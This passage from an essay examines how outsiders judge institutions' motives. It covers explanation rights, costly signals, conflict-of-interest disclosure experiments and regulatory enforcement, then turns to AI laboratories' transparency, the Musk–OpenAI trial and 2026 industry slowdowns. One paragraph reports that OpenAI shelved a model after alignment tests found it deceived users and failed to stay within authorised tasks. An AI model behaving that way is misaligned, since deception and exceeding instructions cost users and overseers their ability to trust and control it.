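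Buijsman replies that an accurate system doesn't guarantee accurate decisions, because people have to use it. In one experiment, people tried to spot deceptive hotel reviews with help from a system that was right 86 per cent of the time. They got 53.9 per cent right, compared with 55.5 per cent without help, because they mostly stuck to their first answer when the system disagreed. This doesn't show that an explanation would have helped, and Buijsman admits that current explanations often fall short. Buijsman would let opaque systems support officials only if the officials can still explain the final decision themselves. The Dutch officials who received a high risk score without any reasons couldn't do that.

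Cordasco and Véliz (2026) criticise the argument from self-advocacy more directly. An explanation helps people stand up for themselves only if it is true and they can check it. But some decisions have no fixed criteria, and decision-makers have to work out what matters as they go. Cordasco and Véliz argue that requiring full, checkable explanations would make these decisions worse, so self-advocacy can't support a general right to explanation. Their argument seems plausible for choosing a chief executive, but it is much weaker for benefits decisions, where the law sets the criteria in advance. They also accept that legality, fairness or trust can sometimes require a full explanation anyway.

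Karlan and Kugelberg (2025), in *No right to an explanation*, reject most versions of a right to an explanation. They argue that the explanations people demand are usually unnecessary, impossible to get or not the best way to achieve what supporters of the right want. They also see no good reason to demand more justification for automated decisions than for similar policies that governments base on social science. They accept that sometimes only an explanation would expose an unjustified decision, but think this happens too rarely to support a general right.

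Robodebt fits their view in one respect, because an independent audit or an honest legal review could have exposed the averaging method before anyone received a letter, and would have protected far more people than individual explanations. But the scheme went ahead even though officials had received legal advice against the method. Audits and reviews work only if somebody commissions them and acts on the results. A right to an explanation lets people look for errors that the institution would rather not find, so it is most valuable where the institution's motives are worst.

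## How can outsiders judge an institution's motives?

Most people can't check how an institution makes its decisions, so they need some other way to tell whether it deserves their trust. Philosophers who study this problem count an expert's interests among the evidence that laypeople can use. But any institution can claim good motives, and even honest disclosure of a conflict of interest can leave people worse off. What an institution does to its own disadvantage is much better evidence than what it promises. People can also rely on visible enforcement of rules, which makes an institution's motives less important.

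### Relying on people who know more

Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, argues that laypeople can rationally believe an expert without seeing or understanding the evidence, if they have good reason to think the expert has good reasons. Hardwig believes that relativity is correct, for example, but lacks the mathematics to read the books that support it. Someone who insisted on working everything out alone would have cruder and less reliable beliefs. Scientists depend on one another in the same way. Hardwig describes a physics article with 99 authors, many of whom wouldn't have known how their colleagues arrived at a particular number in it.

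A layperson can reasonably refuse to believe an expert who has a stake in the answer, is lying or is covering for colleagues. Hardwig notes that such accusations matter more when laypeople make them than when experts do. Other physicists can test a biased physicist's argument and find the flaw, but a layperson has to accept or reject the physicist's word, so the physicist's honesty matters much more. This is a good reason for outsiders to care about motives when they can't check a mechanism.

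How much a person can check varies even within one decision. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, distinguishes esoteric statements, which only experts can assess, from exoteric ones, which anybody can. The housing claimant's list of factors contains both. He knows whether he changed address twice last year, but not whether people who move often are more likely to receive incorrect payments. The list lets him correct a mistake about his own moves, but he has to rely on the agency or someone else who has studied the matter to accept that moving should count against him.

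Hardwig argues that a layperson needs reason to believe both that an expert is acting in good faith and that the expert has done the necessary research. An agency could sincerely want to help claimants but never have tested its scoring system.

### Five kinds of evidence

Goldman lists five kinds of evidence a novice could use to choose between two experts who disagree. Suppose the agency defends its scoring system and a housing charity's statistician says it is unreliable. The table applies Goldman's list to their dispute.

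| Evidence | Example | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The experts' arguments | The charity's statistician answers every point and the agency's doesn't | A skilled debater can seem better informed |
| Agreement from other experts | Ten other agencies use the system | They may have copied one another |
| Credentials and appraisals | A professional body has accredited the system's designers | The novice has to trust the professional body |
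| Interests and biases | The supplier's fee doesn't depend on refusals | Everyone in a field may share a bias |
| Track records | The supplier's earlier systems had low error rates | The novice needs results that a layperson can check |

According to Goldman, if a novice has excellent evidence that one of two experts is biased, no such evidence about the other and nothing else to go on, the novice should trust the other more. Goldman cites a study of research on new cancer drugs, in which 38 per cent of the studies funded by nonprofits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with only 5 per cent of those funded by drug companies. Bias may not explain the whole gap, because companies might pay mainly for studies of drugs they expect to succeed. But a patient with no medical training can easily find out who paid for a study, and has good reason to take the funding into account.

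Agreement among experts is less reliable than it looks. Suppose an expert endorses 80 per cent of true claims and 40 per cent of false ones. If you think a claim is as likely to be true as false, one endorsement should raise your confidence from 50 to 67 per cent. Endorsement by a second, equally reliable expert who judges independently should raise it to 80 per cent. But if the second person only repeats what the first expert says, your confidence should stay at 67 per cent. Goldman shows that a follower who sometimes disagrees also adds nothing if he is as likely to agree with the expert when the expert is wrong as when the expert is right.

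Experts with the same interests can also make the same mistakes. Cain's dissertation *The Dirt on Coming Clean* notes that 11 of the 16 analysts who followed the energy company Enron recommended its shares less than a month before it filed for bankruptcy in 2001. Many investment banks sought business from the companies their analysts rated, and Enron had paid banks $323 million in underwriting fees since 1986. An investor who asked how the banks made their money would have done better than one who relied on the number of recommendations.

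Goldman thinks track records may be a novice's best evidence. Predicting an eclipse in 2130 takes expertise, but anyone outside on the day can see whether the prediction was right. Similarly, if the agency says in January that an outside auditor will publish its error rates by December, a claimant can check in December whether the report has appeared without knowing any statistics. Laypeople can therefore use an institution's record to judge its motives as well as its ability, especially when it has kept promises that had become inconvenient.

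### Why promises are weak evidence

A promise tells you something about an institution's motives only if sincere institutions are more likely to make it than insincere ones. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs on new evidence, shows how much you should learn from it:

odds of sincerity afterwards = odds beforehand × (share of sincere institutions that would do it ÷ share of insincere institutions that would do it)

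Suppose you think an agency is as likely to be sincere as not, and it pledges to treat every claimant fairly. Pledges are easy to make, so perhaps 95 per cent of sincere agencies would make this one, and 90 per cent of insincere agencies. A sincere agency is then only 1.06 times as likely to make the pledge, so hearing it should raise your confidence from 50 per cent to about 51. Now suppose the agency instead does something expensive that 40 per cent of sincere agencies would do but only 10 per cent of insincere ones. A sincere agency is four times as likely to do this, so seeing it should raise your confidence from 50 per cent to 80. These figures are invented for illustration.

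| Confidence that the agency is sincere | Pledge | Expensive act |
|---|---|---|
| Starting at 50%, if the agency does it | 51% | 80% |
| Starting at 50%, if it doesn't | 33% | 40% |
| Starting at 10%, if it does | 10.5% | 31% |

Making the pledge hardly helps the agency, but refusing would look bad, so insincere agencies make it too. About 26 such pledges would provide as much evidence of an agency's motives as one expensive act, but only if each pledge were independent evidence. They wouldn't be, because an agency willing to make one empty pledge would probably make the rest.

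The last row covers an agency with a bad reputation. People who start out 90 per cent sure that it is insincere should still think so after one expensive act, although they should be less sure. A second, independent act of the same kind would make them 64 per cent sure that it is sincere. On these figures, critics who remain unconvinced after a single reform aren't necessarily being stubborn.

The housing agency's outside audit is a costly signal, but expense alone doesn't make an act informative. A large donation to charity often reveals little about motives, because a rich company can afford it whether its motives are good or bad. Enron advertised its managers' philanthropy and academic credentials while hiding many of its business practices, according to *The “Dark Side” of Institutional Trust* (Neal, Shockley and Schilke, 2016).

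Some costs are immediate, as when an agency gives up a contract that would have paid it to refuse claims. Others arise only if the institution breaks a promise, as when it must pay compensation under a contract for missing a deadline. A promise with such a penalty is better evidence of its motives than a promise without one, provided that someone would collect the money.

*Trust in Institutions and Governance* (2020) points out that the ways people establish trust in pairs and small communities often don't work with institutions, so institutions need other reliable ways to signal that they deserve trust. *Decoding Intentions*, a 2023 report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, considers costly signals in artificial intelligence.

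A signal can become less informative once everyone knows about it. If outsiders start to reward agencies for the expensive act and the share of insincere agencies doing it rises from 10 to 30 per cent, seeing it should raise outsiders' confidence that an agency is sincere from 50 per cent to only 57. Outsiders also never know the true percentages and can only estimate them by asking what an institution with worse motives would have lost by doing the same thing.

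### When disclosing a conflict of interest backfires

An institution can also disclose unflattering motives, for example by admitting that it earns more if people follow its advice. Loewenstein, Cain and Sah write in *The Limits of Transparency* that almost all policies on conflicts of interest rely on disclosure. If the audience knows about the conflict, it can treat the advice with more skepticism.

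Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, tested this with 147 students, who acted as estimators or advisers. The estimators guessed the value of six jars of coins and earned more the closer they came. They saw each jar for about ten seconds from about three feet away. The advisers could examine the jars closely and knew that each held between $10 and $30. They wrote down a suggested value for each jar, which the experimenter passed to an estimator.

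Some advisers earned more if the estimator was accurate, and their advice sheets said so. The others earned more if the estimator guessed too high, and half of their advice sheets disclosed this conflict in large bold type just below the suggestion. All advisers also gave the researchers a private estimate, with a bonus for accuracy, so the researchers could compare it with the suggestion and see how far the adviser was exaggerating. The jars were worth $18.16 on average.

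| Average per jar | Shared interest, disclosed | Conflict, not disclosed | Conflict, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Exaggeration (suggestion minus private estimate) | $0.82 | $3.32 | $7.10 |
| Estimator's guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of the estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's earnings | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |

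Disclosure more than doubled the advisers' exaggeration. Estimators who knew about the conflict moved about $2.50 further from the advice, but the advice itself rose by $4. Their errors grew and their earnings fell, although the fall in earnings narrowly missed statistical significance.

The size of the harm is hard to generalise from, because people tended to underestimate the jars. Exaggerated advice sometimes corrected this, which may be why undisclosed conflicts of interest hardly harmed the estimators. When the conflicts were disclosed, the average guess was almost exactly right, but more of the individual guesses were far too high or far too low.

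Cain describes a second experiment that avoided this problem by using the sale prices of four houses in Pittsburgh. The 261 participants had detailed information about the houses, and estimators kept the same adviser throughout. The houses had sold for about $190,000 on average. Advisers who wanted an accurate guess suggested about $204,000. Those with a hidden conflict of interest suggested $236,000, and those who had to disclose their conflict in their own handwriting suggested $255,000. Estimators discounted the advice significantly this time, but disclosure affected earnings in much the same way as in the coin experiment.

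Disclosure makes advice worse, probably for two reasons. Advisers may exaggerate more because they expect people to discount what they say. They may also feel less guilty about misleading someone who has been warned, an effect called moral licensing. *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) examined both mechanisms in later experiments.

People find it hard to ignore a number once they have seen it. Cain and Moore gave 112 students a figure that was 50 per cent too high or too low before asking them questions such as the size of the US population. Some students read that the figure came from someone who wanted them to answer too high or too low. The figures strongly affected the students' answers, and the warnings made no significant difference.

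Other laboratory experiments have found that disclosure helps. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, argue that such experiments often make it unrealistically clear that the person disclosing is lying on purpose. In medicine, for example, a doctor's bias may be unintentional, so patients have little idea how much to discount the doctor's advice. Deck and Tracy, in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, studied a similar coin-jar market in which advisers had reputations to protect, and suggest that mandatory disclosure may be unnecessary when advisers compete for clients. A benefits agency has no competitors, so this does little to help the housing claimant.

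Unlike the estimators, the claimant isn't deciding how far to follow advice, because the agency makes the decision. If he learned that the agency earned a bonus for every refusal, he couldn't discount the refusal, but he could appeal or tell a journalist. Disclosure may therefore be more useful to him than it was to the estimators. But officials who had declared the bonus might also feel freer to earn it. The estimators earned most when their advisers had no conflict of interest, which suggests that an agency should remove such a bonus if it can, rather than just disclose it.

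### Faking good faith

Institutions benefit from trust whether or not they deserve it. Neal and colleagues review ways to gain trust without becoming more trustworthy. In one experiment they cite, seeing judges' robes, a gavel and a temple-like courthouse made people more willing to go along with rulings they disagreed with. In another, people trusted confident advisers more and made less effort to check how often those advisers had been wrong. People with little power, including many benefit claimants, seem especially likely to trust the powerful, perhaps because distrusting someone you depend on is uncomfortable.

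Fair procedures can serve the same purpose. Neal and colleagues cite MacCoun's 2005 warning that the findings of procedural justice research could leave people open to manipulation and exploitation. If courtesy and a chance to speak make people more willing to cooperate, an authority can offer both without intending to listen. In the 1990 experiment on work targets, a chance to comment made the procedure seem fairer even when it came too late to change the targets. An agency could similarly phone every claimant before refusing the claim, even if it had already decided.

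In the Swedish experiments on biased managers, a chance to speak did little for people who already doubted the manager's impartiality. So fake consultation is likely to work best on people who trust the institution, who are also the least likely to check.

Explanations can mislead in much the same way. If the agency wanted to refuse recent migrants, it could give points for frequent changes of address, which might be more common among them. Even an accurate list of factors would then hide the rule's purpose. The agency could also leave a factor off the list, and the claimant would have no way to know. Judging by the small study of food recommendations, people may also trust an explanation that has little content.

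The two main ways to explain algorithms to citizens are to tell them what would have changed the result and to make the system itself transparent. Pamuk argues in *Beyond Transparency* that both leave citizens dependent in troubling ways on officials and AI experts, who provide the information or help interpret it. Explanations therefore don't remove the need to judge other people's motives.

### The costs of demanding openness

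More transparency may not expose these tricks. In *Trust and Transparency*, one of the BBC's 2002 Reith Lectures, the philosopher Onora O'Neill argues that openness destroys secrecy but may do little to limit deception, and can even make deception worse. Nguyen's *Transparency is Surveillance* reports her argument that people who know everything they write will become public have reason to be less truthful. For example, a head teacher who expects a pupil to read a reference may write something bland and useless.

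In excerpts published by the University of Cambridge, O'Neill points out that we wouldn't need trust if we had guarantees or proof. Any system for checking on people eventually depends on trusting somebody. The aim should therefore be well-placed trust, and people need evidence that helps them decide whom to trust. By this standard, a disclosure that increases trust in every agency has failed, because it has also increased trust in the bad ones.

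A disclosure can also lower trust in people who deserve it. *Lying increases trust in science* (2025) concludes that lying is currently the best way to raise public trust in science, because people idealise science as infallible. It considers this a serious problem and recommends teaching people what science is really like. The housing agency would face a similar difficulty if it published its error rates. A claimant who assumed that computers don't make mistakes might be shocked that the system wrongly refused 3 in every 100 people who qualified, even if caseworkers had wrongly refused 8.

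Nguyen thinks O'Neill understates the damage. O'Neill worries that experts will invent public reasons for what they do, while Nguyen worries that they will change what they do so that outsiders can understand it. For years Charity Navigator, which rates American charities to help donors find well-run ones, relied mainly on how little each charity spent on overheads such as administration and staff. Charities cut these costs so far to improve their ratings that some had too few staff to do their work.

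Nguyen argues that surveillance of experts is justified when the stakes are high and there is good reason to suspect corruption, but that people should recognise that it restricts good judgement as well as bad. *Glass Hospitals* makes a related point about medicine, where trust between patients and professionals also depends on discretion.

Both kinds of transparency can do this damage. If caseworkers have to justify each decision with a score, they may ignore hardship that the score doesn't measure. If the agency publishes its error rates, managers may concentrate on the errors that the auditor counts. Publishing the terms of the supplier's contract carries less risk, because nobody has to translate an expert judgement into public language. This is a modest advantage of disclosing incentives, although the coin-jar experiment suggests that disclosure works best when the incentives are good.

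Nguyen's argument is also weaker for benefits decisions than for medicine or art. The law sets out who qualifies for housing support, so a caseworker who can't explain a refusal in ordinary language has probably misunderstood the rules.

### Enforcing rules instead of judging motives

Knowles and Richards don't think the public should have to do most of this work. They argue that people meet far too many AI systems to assess each one, and that people don't assess other complicated parts of modern life individually before trusting them either. A hospital patient rarely investigates the doctor's training or character. The white coat reassures the patient, who assumes that someone checks who may wear it.

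Drawing on the sociologist Anthony Giddens, "The Sanction of Authority" (Knowles and Richards, 2021) argues that the public needs to see three things working together: recognisable signs of what counts as trustworthy AI, norms with real penalties for breaking them, and authorities with the power to enforce them. Companies would document their systems in a standard form for outside auditors. Regulators would build up something like case law on which systems are acceptable, and would announce when they had removed a harmful one. The paper argues that trust is stronger when it rests on checks and balances than when it depends on the benevolence of powerful people.

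On Knowles and Richards's view, explaining AI to the public does not directly increase trust and may even reduce it, by suggesting that people have to judge for themselves whether a system is safe. The experiments offer little support for that prediction. Explanations have raised trust slightly on average, and clearly did so in the Dutch study of the police fraud tool. But those experiments explained one system at a time, and few measured trust in AI as a whole, which is what Knowles and Richards are writing about.

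Their main point is easier to defend. Suppose that without enforcement a well-meaning agency follows the rules in 95 per cent of cases and a badly motivated one in 40 per cent. If inspectors reliably catch and punish violations, the badly motivated agency might follow the rules in 90 per cent of cases, even though its motives are no better. Learning about its motives would then change your expectations by only 5 percentage points instead of 55.

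This works only as far as the rules are good. Stricter enforcement of the Dutch rules on childcare benefits, for example, would have harmed more families. Motives matter most where rules leave officials some discretion and in new fields that have no rules yet.

The enforcers also have motives. Australians had a tribunal and an ombudsman to protect them from Robodebt, but the scheme continued for years. A regulator may depend on the industry for information or future jobs, or on a minister for its budget. As O'Neill points out, every system of checks finally rests on trust, so the public would have to judge whether the regulator is able and willing to act.

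There is little direct evidence on whether visible enforcement raises public trust in AI. The Dutch experiment on regulators suggests that punishing an offender can raise trust in the regulator, but it didn't measure trust in the regulated organisations. The American surveys of company decisions tested only the effect of having an audit, not the effect of acting on its findings.

Knowles and Richards offer enforcement as a third answer to what would make the public trust AI, because a person could rely on it without understanding a system or believing in its maker's good intentions. But enforcement still requires both kinds of transparency. Auditors have to know how a system works before they can judge it, and Knowles and Richards say that a system nobody can explain to the relevant experts shouldn't be used in decisions. The public needs evidence about the regulator's independence and record,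 which is much easier to assess than every institution that uses AI. The housing claimant might deal with dozens of automated systems in a year, but he would have to judge only a few regulators, and could start by looking at whom they had punished.

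## What do AI laboratories reveal about their motives, and who believes them?

The companies that build the most capable AI models say they want the technology to be safe and to benefit everyone. Most of what they publish is about their models, as are most of the disclosures that laws require and scorecards grade. Evidence about the companies' own interests tends to come from lawsuits, from rules written for investors and from decisions that require a company to give something up. In 2026, OpenAI shelved a model it had planned to release and Anthropic delayed training its next one. Both decisions are better evidence of good motives than a promise, but it is hard to tell how much either company gave up.

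### What the scorecard counts

The most detailed count of what these companies disclose is a yearly index of foundation models, the large general-purpose models that other products are built on. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies on 100 indicators. The average was about 41, down from 58 a year earlier. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14.

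The scores fell partly because the team made several indicators harder to satisfy, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). But companies also became less cooperative. Only 30 per cent of those the team contacted agreed to submit a report, compared with 74 per cent the year before. The scores are somewhat dated. According to Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025), they cover models such as Claude 4 and OpenAI's o3, which newer models have since replaced.

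The indicators cover the resources that went into a model (34), the model itself (30) and how people get and use it (36). None of their titles mentions a company's mission, ownership, revenue or lobbying. This gap is surprising because Wan and colleagues write that companies' incentives shape how AI develops.

A few indicators do come close to revealing motives. They cover the five largest government contracts, protection for whistleblowers, and how a company divides its computing power among its teams. The last could be very informative, because a company that calls safety its priority could publish the share of computing power its safety researchers get, and that figure would embarrass a company that neglected safety.

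The companies in the index don't offer much mechanistic explanation either. Six of them, including Google, OpenAI and xAI, scored zero for disclosing basic information about their models, such as size and design. Companies are more willing to publish test results, usually in a system card, a report that accompanies a new model. But outsiders often can't reproduce the tests, and no company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the test questions. A system card is therefore more like the housing agency's error rates than its list of factors, except that the company usually produces the figures itself.

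High scores aren't necessarily a sign of good motives. The top three companies sell mainly to other businesses, which can ask for documents before they sign a contract. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI scored in the middle. Wan and colleagues suspect that these five companies want to avoid an embarrassingly low score but gain little from a high one.

The index is more open about its own possible conflict of interest. One of its authors took a job at Google in October 2025. The paper discloses this, says the scores were final by then, and names the colleague who independently reviewed that author's work.

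### What the law requires

Three American states have passed laws for the largest AI developers. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, makes them publish a safety framework explaining how they assess and limit catastrophic risks. It also protects whistleblowers and requires developers to report serious incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027 and sets a 72-hour deadline instead, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the same time. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes it as the first state law to require yearly independent audits of these developers, starting in 2028.

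These duties are mainly about risk and performance, but they can reveal something about motives. SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks, and about whether a large developer is following its own framework. A developer that publishes a framework is therefore making a promise backed by a modest penalty. The strictest rules apply to companies with yearly revenue of at least $500 million, so the maximum fine of $1 million per violation is at most 0.2 per cent of their yearly revenue.

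Outsiders learn about AI companies' interests mostly through laws that have nothing to do with AI. The Next Web's *Musk loses OpenAI lawsuit* reports that OpenAI became a public benefit corporation in October 2025, with its original nonprofit owning about 26 per cent and Microsoft 27 per cent. A public benefit corporation's directors have to weigh a stated public benefit alongside shareholders' profits. Anthropic has the same legal form and already trades on the stock market, while OpenAI is preparing to. Listed companies have to publish accounts and disclose business risks to investors, and lobbyists in Washington have to report what they spend. This information shows who would gain from each choice when profit and safety conflict, but not which choice directors will make.

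| Disclosure | What it helps outsiders judge | Why companies provide it |
|---|---|---|
| Mission statements and essays | Stated rationale | Choice |
| Training data and model design | Mechanism | Mostly choice, with some legal duties |
| System cards and test results | Performance | Custom, and partly state law |
| Safety frameworks and incident reports | Performance, and whether a company keeps its word | State law |
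| Ownership, accounts and lobbying | Motive | Mainly company, securities and lobbying law |
| Private diaries and emails | Motive | Lawsuits |

### OpenAI's mission in court

The last row of the table comes from Elon Musk's case against OpenAI. Musk co-founded OpenAI as a nonprofit in 2015, left its board three years later and now runs a competitor, SpaceXAI. In 2024 he sued OpenAI and two of its leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, alleging that they had broken a charitable trust and enriched themselves by turning OpenAI into a business. He wanted the court to undo the for-profit structure and direct $150 billion in damages to a charitable trust.

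In May 2026, after three weeks of testimony, a jury in Oakland took two hours to reject Elon Musk's claims against OpenAI. Goldman (2026), in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*, reports that the jury found only that Musk had sued too late. Its verdict was advisory, but the judge agreed and dismissed the case. Neither the judge nor the jury decided whether OpenAI had abandoned its mission.

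The trial did make private evidence public. In November 2017, Brockman wrote in a diary that he didn't want to say the founders were committed to the nonprofit. "If three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie," he added, according to *OpenAI Co-Founder Greg Brockman Defends Company's For-Profit Pivot*. (A b-corp is a type of for-profit company.) Musk's lawyers treated the diaries as key evidence that Brockman and Altman had misled him, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*. The lines show that at least one founder was privately considering a for-profit company in 2017, which no charter or mission statement would have revealed. But someone reluctant to make a promise he might break could have written the same lines, so they don't show that Brockman cared more about money than about the mission.

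OpenAI's side attacked Musk's motives in return. According to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026), Altman testified that Musk had wanted to profit from OpenAI and control it, and cited Musk's early push for a controlling stake or a merger with Tesla. OPB's *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (2026) reports that OpenAI's lawyers accused Musk of sour grapes and of trying to damage a competitor. Both sides could be right, since a self-interested rival can still make an accurate complaint.

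The public nearly missed all of this. OpenAI had twice asked the judge to end the case early, arguing that Musk had sued too late. The judge refused both times because the two sides disputed the facts, according to the Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission*. As with Robodebt, the most revealing documents came out years after the decisions they concerned, and only because someone with enough money or authority went looking for them.

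The case also shows how much a promise built into an organization's structure depends on who can enforce it. In 2015, people could reasonably have taken OpenAI's nonprofit status as strong evidence of its motives, since it limited what the founders could earn, but the founders were able to change it. The verdict left open whether donors can challenge such a change. California's attorney general set safety conditions before approving the 2025 conversion, and these are probably better evidence of how OpenAI will behave than its original charter was, because an outside official can enforce them.

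### Asking for a slowdown

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging the industry to slow down. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest AI laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. Amodei published a sequel on 30 November, the same day that Altman and Brockman argued for shared limits on how far AI may surpass people. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed a British proposal for a global pact to keep humans in control.

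*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) contains an unusually long account of a company's motives. Amodei writes that he went into AI hoping to treat diseases, including some that had affected his family, and then became worried about its risks. He argues that a careful company near the front of the race can make others more careful, because they have to compete with it for staff and customers. For example, he asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices attracted them. He also admits that being ahead speeds up the whole field. He thinks Anthropic's record supports this strategy because the company has repeatedly given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission.

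This stated rationale may well be sincere, but it recommends staying near the front of the race, which a company interested only in profit would also do. Anthropic's position in the race is therefore no evidence for either motive. The informative cases are those in which the mission conflicted with profit.

Amodei proposes a law with five elements:

- Companies would have to assess the risks of each new leading model.
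- Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test it.
- Evaluators with roughly the same access as employees would work inside the companies.
- A company would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.
- The government could block training or releases that posed an unacceptable risk.

David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council on science and technology, called the plan "regulatory capture", which usually means that an industry has got its regulator to serve its interests. Sacks argues that the rules would impose fixed costs that big companies can absorb and small ones can't. This is a serious objection to the first three elements, because a risk assessment costs about the same whether a company has ten customers or ten million. The objection would be weaker if the law exempted small companies, as the strictest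 parts of the state laws do. But as VandeHei and Allen point out, safety advocates also worry about smaller models that anybody can download and alter. If the law covered those, Sacks's objection would regain much of its strength.

The objection seems weaker for the waiting period, which would fall on the companies with the strongest models, including Anthropic, and give their rivals a little time to catch up. A company that only wanted to burden smaller competitors would have little reason to ask for it.

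Trump also doubted the companies' motives, but for nearly the opposite reason. He asked why they would want regulation that "will drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy", and called efforts to limit the technology part of a "conspiracy", according to Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*. If he is right about the cost, asking for the regulation is a very costly signal, provided the companies expect to get it. They risk little by asking if Sacks is right, or if they expect Congress to reject the law. By early December there was no federal law, so the request had cost them little.

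Other critics suspect collusion. On 18 September, four paying AI subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI on behalf of a proposed nationwide class. They allege that the leaders' public agreement on 12 September broke antitrust law, because customers get less for their money if rivals agree to improve their products more slowly. They don't object to each company slowing down by itself, or to companies asking the government for rules. Senator Josh Hawley has said there is "no world" in which he would give these companies an antitrust exemption.

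The plaintiffs have a point about evidence as well as law, because an agreement to slow down looks much the same to customers whether its purpose is safety or higher profits. A company that slows down alone gives stronger evidence of its motives, since it risks losing business to its rivals. But the same risk discourages sincere companies from slowing down. In July, senior employees of several laboratories signed a statement acknowledging "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. Amodei had asked for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could discuss safety, while Altman said that they didn't need to wait for one.

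The critics have interests too. Sacks serves an administration that wants American companies to outpace China, and the plaintiffs want to represent millions of subscribers. Outsiders therefore shouldn't treat either side as a neutral expert on the other's motives, although the critics' interests don't make their arguments wrong any more than Anthropic's share price makes Amodei's wrong.

### Two delays

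Two days after the first essay, *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (Bolt, 2026) reported Sacks's reply that AI companies don't need Washington's permission to slow down. This is a fair test of their sincerity, and two companies have since partly met it.

OpenAI acted first, although it held back a release and did not slow its research. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, reported on 28 September that OpenAI had dropped plans to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The reported problems included deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks. A later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November.

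OpenAI gave up at least some sales and admitted to an embarrassing failure. But a model that deceives its users and exceeds its instructions is also a bad product, so a company that cared only about profit might have held it back to avoid complaints, lawsuits or more bad publicity. The decision is good evidence that test results can stop a release at OpenAI, but weaker evidence of the company's motives for stopping it.

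In November, Anthropic announced that it had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January. Pretraining is the first and usually largest stage of training. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. He says no incident prompted the delay, and calls six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

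If Anthropic were three months ahead of its nearest rival, losing six weeks would cut its lead almost in half. The actual loss is probably smaller, because its research continues during the delay. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports a forecast by the AI Futures Project, a research group that would prefer a pause in AI research and development. According to its model, the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though the group thinks this estimate is slightly too low.

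Anthropic also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using each new leading model to help develop the next. Lifland thinks this matters more, if the company keeps it up. In the group's model, the wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four weeks. The 60 to 90 day wait that Amodei wants the law to require would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. These estimates are all very uncertain.

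The forecasts measure how much the delays help the world, but how strongly the delays indicate Anthropic's motives depends on what it gave up. A company could make a large sacrifice that achieved almost nothing. So the figure of two to three days doesn't show that the delay was insincere, although it does suggest that people shouldn't feel much safer because of it.

Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*, relays a Reuters report that Anthropic's shares rose about 8 per cent in early trading on the announcement, which suggests that investors didn't see it as a sacrifice. If slowing down raises a company's value, a company with worse motives might do it too. One morning's trading is weak evidence, though. Investors may have been relieved that the news wasn't worse, or thought better security was worth a short wait.

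| Act | What it may have cost | Why a company with worse motives might do it too |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | Sales of a new model, and some embarrassment | A deceptive model could drive customers away |
| Anthropic delays pretraining | Up to six weeks of its lead | Its research continues, and better security protects its own property |
| Anthropic waits 14 days before using new models for research | Slower research after every new model | It can end the experiment |
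| Anthropic admits embedded evaluators | Outsiders may find and report faults | It may expect the law to require them soon |

The last act could be the most useful, because it would make the others easier to check. Outsiders can't tell from an essay whether Anthropic had planned to start pretraining in November. An evaluator inside the company could find out, but the public would benefit only if the evaluator were free to tell them.

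Employees already know much more than the public, and many are worried. Six days before Amodei's second essay, Axios reported that many people at OpenAI and Anthropic thought their most powerful internal models could no longer be safely released, and that some wanted to stop training new ones. This fits the view that the companies' warnings are sincere, since staff who own shares have little to gain from spreading such fears. But it also suggests that Anthropic may have timed its announcement to tell its own story before reporters did. VandeHei and Allen note that the essay confirmed part of the Axios report.

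The delays should persuade an open-minded person, though not necessarily a firm sceptic, that the companies are somewhat more sincere than their promises alone would suggest. *Washington's message to AI execs* (Curi, 2026) reports that Washington was losing patience with AI leaders by October, so further warnings from them were unlikely to change many minds there.

### Auditors by the end of the year

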